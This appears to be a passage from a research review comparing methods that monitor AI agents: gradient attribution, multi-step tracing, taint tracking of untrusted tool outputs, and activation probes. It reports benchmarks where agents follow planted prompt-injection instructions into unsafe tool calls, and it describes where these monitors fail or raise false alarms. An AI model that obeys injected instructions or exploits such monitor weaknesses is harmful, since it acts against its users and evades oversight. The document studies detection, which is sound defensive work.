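A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if one part of its input changed very slightly. The software can calculate it for every token in the history in one backward pass through the model, so it doesn't need to delete anything. Liu and colleagues use gradients to answer a question about one part of an action, such as where the amount of a refund came from. Their method has five steps:

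1. A template turns the question into an alternative action that leaves this part open, such as "issue a refund without committing to an amount".
2. A small open model reads the history and both actions, labelled A and B. The software measures how strongly the model favours the real action, then swaps the labels and averages the two results.
3. The gradient of this preference gives each token i in the history a sensitivity, aᵢ.
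4. The software multiplies aᵢ by a factor that depends on Rᵢ, the similarity between the token and the words of the question.
5. It adds up the results for each step of the run and divides by the square root of n, the number of tokens in the step, so that long outputs don't rank first merely because they are long.

The score of a step is therefore

(1/√n) × Σ aᵢ e^(Rᵢ/τ)

The constant τ controls how much the wording of the question matters. At τ = 0.1, the value used with two of the three small models, a token with a similarity of 0.3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a similarity of zero. The results suggest that the method still does more than match words. Adding the similarity factor raised the mean reciprocal rank of the annotated source by 0.005 to 0.070, while contrasting the two actions, instead of using the gradient of the recorded action alone, raised it by 0.091 to 0.131.

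To test the method, Liu and colleagues used the 1,396 questions described earlier, which they call A3Bench. The runs come from two existing benchmarks, τ²-bench and AgentDojo. The agent was GPT-4.1 in 1,141 of them and Qwen3.5-9B in the rest. This is how often three small models ranked the right source first on the 1,041 test questions about GPT-4.1:

| Model doing the analysis | ContextCite | Leave-one-out | Gradient method |
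|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 42.4% | 45.2% | 37.8% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 37.6% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.9% | 34.3% | 53.5% |

ContextCite and leave-one-out weren't given the question, so they produced the same ranking whichever part of the action it was about. The gradient method's results in this comparison are therefore partly due to its having more information. It also needs less computation, with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes per question for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite.

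The complete system combines all three small models. If they agree on a source, the system returns it. If not, a slightly larger model chooses among the candidates that any of them ranked in its top three. This system identified the right source for 64.5 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that read the whole run and answered directly, was right for 60.4 percent. The comparison did not include newer models.

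The overall figures hide large differences between kinds of question:

| Question | A3Bench system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The small models did worst on questions about where a value came from, such as which tool output supplied the amount of a refund. In 73.3 percent of their errors on these questions, they picked a later mention of the value. In one run, the agent found the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history, used it to change a pending order, and then used it to update the customer's address. The system identified the order change as the source of the ZIP code in the address, but the annotated source is the order history. A replay with a different ZIP code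 in the order history would probably support the annotation, because an agent that copied the code would use the new one in both places.

All these scores are measured against labels that GPT-5.6 drafted and people checked. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2 percent of the 109 cases that both examined, but across the whole benchmark, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6 percent of cases because another source was also plausible. The reviewers discussed those cases and settled on one source for each. Leaving the flagged cases out didn't change which system had the highest source accuracy. But a monitor gets no credit for naming the other plausible source, even though replays could show that the action depended on both.

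Liu and colleagues say that their traces describe evidence visible in the history and don't establish causal mechanisms inside the model that acted. In their results for runs by Qwen3.5-9B, gradients from two Granite models ranked the annotated sources better than Qwen's own gradients did, although the Granite models agreed with Qwen's actions much less often. If the labels recorded what the agent had depended on, its own gradients should have ranked the sources better. The result makes more sense if the labels record what a careful reader would pick, though gradients may be a poor measure of dependence in that model.

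### Tracing a claim through several steps

The methods so far search the whole history for sources at once, and may stop at the last place where the information appeared. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline customer service agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single pass over the history ranks the cancellation confirmation highest as a source, though it doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier message in which the agent had combined the customer's health reason with an insurance field in the booking.

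Tokengeist traces such a chain by finding up to three earlier turns that seem most relevant to the claim, then repeating the search for each of those turns. When it reaches a tool output, it goes to the call that requested the output and looks for the source of the call's arguments. It stops at user messages and system instructions, or after eight rounds. In the refund run, it might go from the e-mail to the refund, then to the shipping record and the call that opened it, and finally to the order number in the customer's complaint.

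The tracer can score each step with any method, including attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces a new one. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, used some to choose the tracer's settings, and tested it on the other 3,592. In the conversations from TauBench, a customer-service benchmark, the two best attention-based methods found an average of 18 percent of the original sources in a single pass and 87 percent with repeated tracing.

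The increase comes partly from how the benchmark defines an original source. It counts only the user and system messages where a chain ends, so the shipping record in the refund run would be an intermediate step, and a single pass that correctly picked the record would have found none of the original sources. The 87 percent also includes no penalty for naming incorrect turns. A tracer that scored turns only by the similarity of their text raised the share of original sources found on TauBench from 39.8 to 76.5 percent, but its F1 for the links between turns, which combines precision and recall, was only 14.7 percent. The tracer therefore got most of the path wrong even when it reached the right original source.

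The F1 for all turns in the chain, including intermediate steps, is a better figure for someone interested in tool outputs. With average attention, it rose on TauBench from 24.4 to 67.8 percent for a Llama model and from 23.8 to 70.6 percent for a Qwen model. Even after these large improvements, the traces still contain many incorrect turns or omit correct ones.

Language models produced the reference annotation. GPT-5.4 selected the passages and drew the first set of chains. Three newer models then redrew the chains, and a majority vote among those three decided the final version. The researchers reviewed the first set of chains for 100 passages and settled the 1.1 percent of cases in which no two models agreed closely. They say the scores measure agreement with this annotation, not with the model's internal causal graph.

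They also report tests on "replays" that leave every tool output unchanged. The model that does the tracing rewrites every assistant message in the conversation, and the test keeps only passages whose whole annotated chain survives the rewriting. This shows that the method also works when the same model writes and traces the messages, but not what would have happened if a tool had returned something else.

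### Following untrusted information

In ordinary software, taint tracking labels data from an untrusted source and follows the label as the program copies the data. This fails in an agent because a language model may paraphrase what it read, or be influenced by it without repeating any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to reconstruct the flow of untrusted data from the record of a finished run. The user lists the tools that may return untrusted text, such as a web search, and the tools that could do harm, such as sending an e-mail.

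For each potentially harmful call, NeuroTaint looks for traces of earlier untrusted outputs. It adds a unique code to the outputs and checks whether the code appears in the call's arguments. It then looks for shared text, and after that for similar meaning, first in the whole output and then in smaller pieces. It also labels anything the agent stores in memory, so that it can link a call to a page the agent read days earlier. Because of the added code, the agent reads slightly different text than it would without the monitor.

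If none of these checks finds a match, NeuroTaint runs a causal check, which replaces the untrusted output with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found". A language model then reads a description of both versions and judges whether the agent would still make the call in the second one. One example in the paper describes this step as querying the agent again, but the prompt is written for a separate judge that predicts what the agent would do. Cai and colleagues also count the check among the auditor's own model queries, with an average length of 457 tokens. NeuroTaint therefore predicts the result of a replay without running one. The neutral text also leaves information missing, and real agents often respond to missing information by retrying or guessing.

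The test set, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios spread over 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence the harmful call. The comparison system is FIDES, which relies mainly on whether a path exists from an untrusted tool to a harmful one. GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
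| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

FIDES is a weak comparison here. A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. NeuroTaint also scores well above that baseline, but its 16 false alarms are concentrated in the hardest cases. It wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the call merely covered the same topic as the untrusted text, but only one of the 180 in which the two tools occurred in the same run without any flow between them.

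Its cutoff for similar meaning also varied. It was usually 0.60, but it was 0.95 for what Cai and colleagues call "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the scenarios without any flow, the settings gave the software information about the right answers and made false alarms less likely.

Cai and colleagues set the labels when they designed the scenarios, writing each one so that the untrusted text should or should not matter. Two of them reviewed all the templates and a sample of the runs. Each run keeps its scenario's label whatever the agent does. NeuroTaint's recall was 0.935 when GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents, but it fell to 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the stronger models often resisted the attack before reaching the harmful call. In such a run, nothing harmful depended on the untrusted text, so reporting nothing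 is correct, but the benchmark counts it as a miss.

This makes the causal check especially hard to judge. NeuroTaint detected 37 of the 40 scenarios in which the untrusted text was meant to change the agent's choice of tool without appearing in the call. The design of those scenarios makes it likely that the text influenced the agent, but confirming this in each run would require replaying it with the text removed.

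### Probes that read the model's activity

Sinha's main test of whether a probe can predict unsafe tool calls used 280 cases from AgentDojo's office tasks, 240 with a planted instruction and 40 without. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, chose its own next action at temperature zero. A case counted as unsafe if the agent's first call was to a tool that the planted instruction required.

The reference is therefore the agent's observed behaviour, not annotation or replay. This is more objective than a reader's opinion, but it only shows that the unsafe call came after the instruction. The clean cases could help test dependence by showing whether the agent makes the same call on the same user task without the instruction. Sinha uses them to measure whether probes detect exposure, not to label individual calls this way.

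As described earlier, the original probe separated exposed cases from clean ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000) but predicted unsafe actions poorly. Its AUROC for them was 0.629 when it could use every step, and 0.672 when it could use only the steps before the action. Retraining on exposed cases helped, but the best result also came from a different type of probe:

| Trained on | Type of monitor | AUROC for the coming unsafe action |
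|---|---|---|
| All cases | Simple probe | 0.672 |
| Exposed cases | Simple probe | 0.763 |
| Exposed cases | Logistic probe | 0.853 |
| Exposed cases | Classifier of the visible text | 0.855 |

The simple probe compares the model's activity with the average for each group of cases, while the logistic probe learns a separate weight for each number in that activity. Choosing better training cases raised the score from 0.672 to 0.763, about half of the total improvement, and changing the probe produced the rest. A logistic probe trained on all the cases would show whether the two changes contribute separately or depend on each other.

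The difference between the logistic probe and the text classifier was −0.003, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.050. Both would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 90 percent of the unsafe actions, the probe would flag 34.3 percent of the exposed cases in which the agent behaved safely, and the text classifier 39.4 percent.

The logistic probe also generalized poorly to new attacks. On office tasks with four other styles of planted instruction, its AUROC dropped to 0.572, while the simple probe reached 0.756 and the text classifier 0.794. On travel tasks, the simple probe did best, with 0.837. These comparisons include only 33 and 15 unsafe actions, respectively, so they support the conclusion that the logistic probe's advantage is fragile more strongly than they support any ranking of the monitors.

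Another of Sinha's tests is relevant to NeuroTaint's causal check. Qwen read the same text as the monitors and estimated how likely it was itself to obey the planted instruction. Its estimates detected exposure to the instruction almost perfectly (AUROC 0.985) but were much worse at predicting its own next action (0.615). A judge that predicts whether an agent would still make a call may have the same weakness. The comparison is loose, because NeuroTaint's judge looks back at a call the agent has already made, and a larger model might predict better.

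Sinha also tried a tool that translates the model's activity into a written description. A classifier trained on these descriptions had an AUROC of 0.570 for unsafe actions, or 0.704 when it used three descriptions of each moment instead of one. The descriptions were unreliable as explanations. One mentioned a savings balance that appeared in neither the agent's calendar task nor the planted text, so an investigator who took it literally would look for a source that didn't exist.

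Even the best of these probes predicts only whether the agent will obey an instruction that shouldn't be there. It can't be used to determine whether an ordinary refund depended on the policy page or the shipping record. Extending it to do so would require labeled training examples for many kinds of output.

### Estimates checked by running the agent again

The tests closest to a replay reference come from research with other aims. *TRACER* examines how much of each tool output to keep in the context of an agent that answers business questions from a company's data. Shortening an output saves tokens, but the agent has to call the tool again if it later needs what was cut.

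A small neural network learns from finished runs to predict how often the agent will repeat each call and how many tokens the run will use. To estimate the effect of shortening one output, the software makes two predictions:

predicted effect = cost with the chosen lengths − cost with this output in full and the others unchanged

The cost is 0.1 times the predicted number of repeated calls plus 0.3 times a measure of the predicted tokens. The network's predictions of repeated calls had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual numbers on runs it hadn't trained on. That alone doesn't show that it can estimate effects, since a network could do well just by learning that agents repeat some calls more than others. The correlation was 0.66 on the paired runs described in the previous section, which are a better test because they changed how much of a single output the agent kept.

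That reference is a replay, but it measures how many calls and tokens the agent uses. Suppose the software removes the length of the delay from the shipping record, and the agent guesses it instead of looking again and refunds the wrong amount. The number of calls and tokens would hardly change, so the predicted and measured effects could both be close to zero even though the refund depended on the missing figure. The runs also shorten outputs rather than replace them with false ones, so they have the same difficulty with gaps as other tests based on deletion.

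BranchPoint-Latent, the predictor described earlier, also uses replays as a reference, but those replays only removed events. Lin and colleagues changed the content of records in SafeActBench, but they scored the agents, not a monitor. A search found no 2026 studies that score an evidence-use monitor directly on substituted tool outputs.
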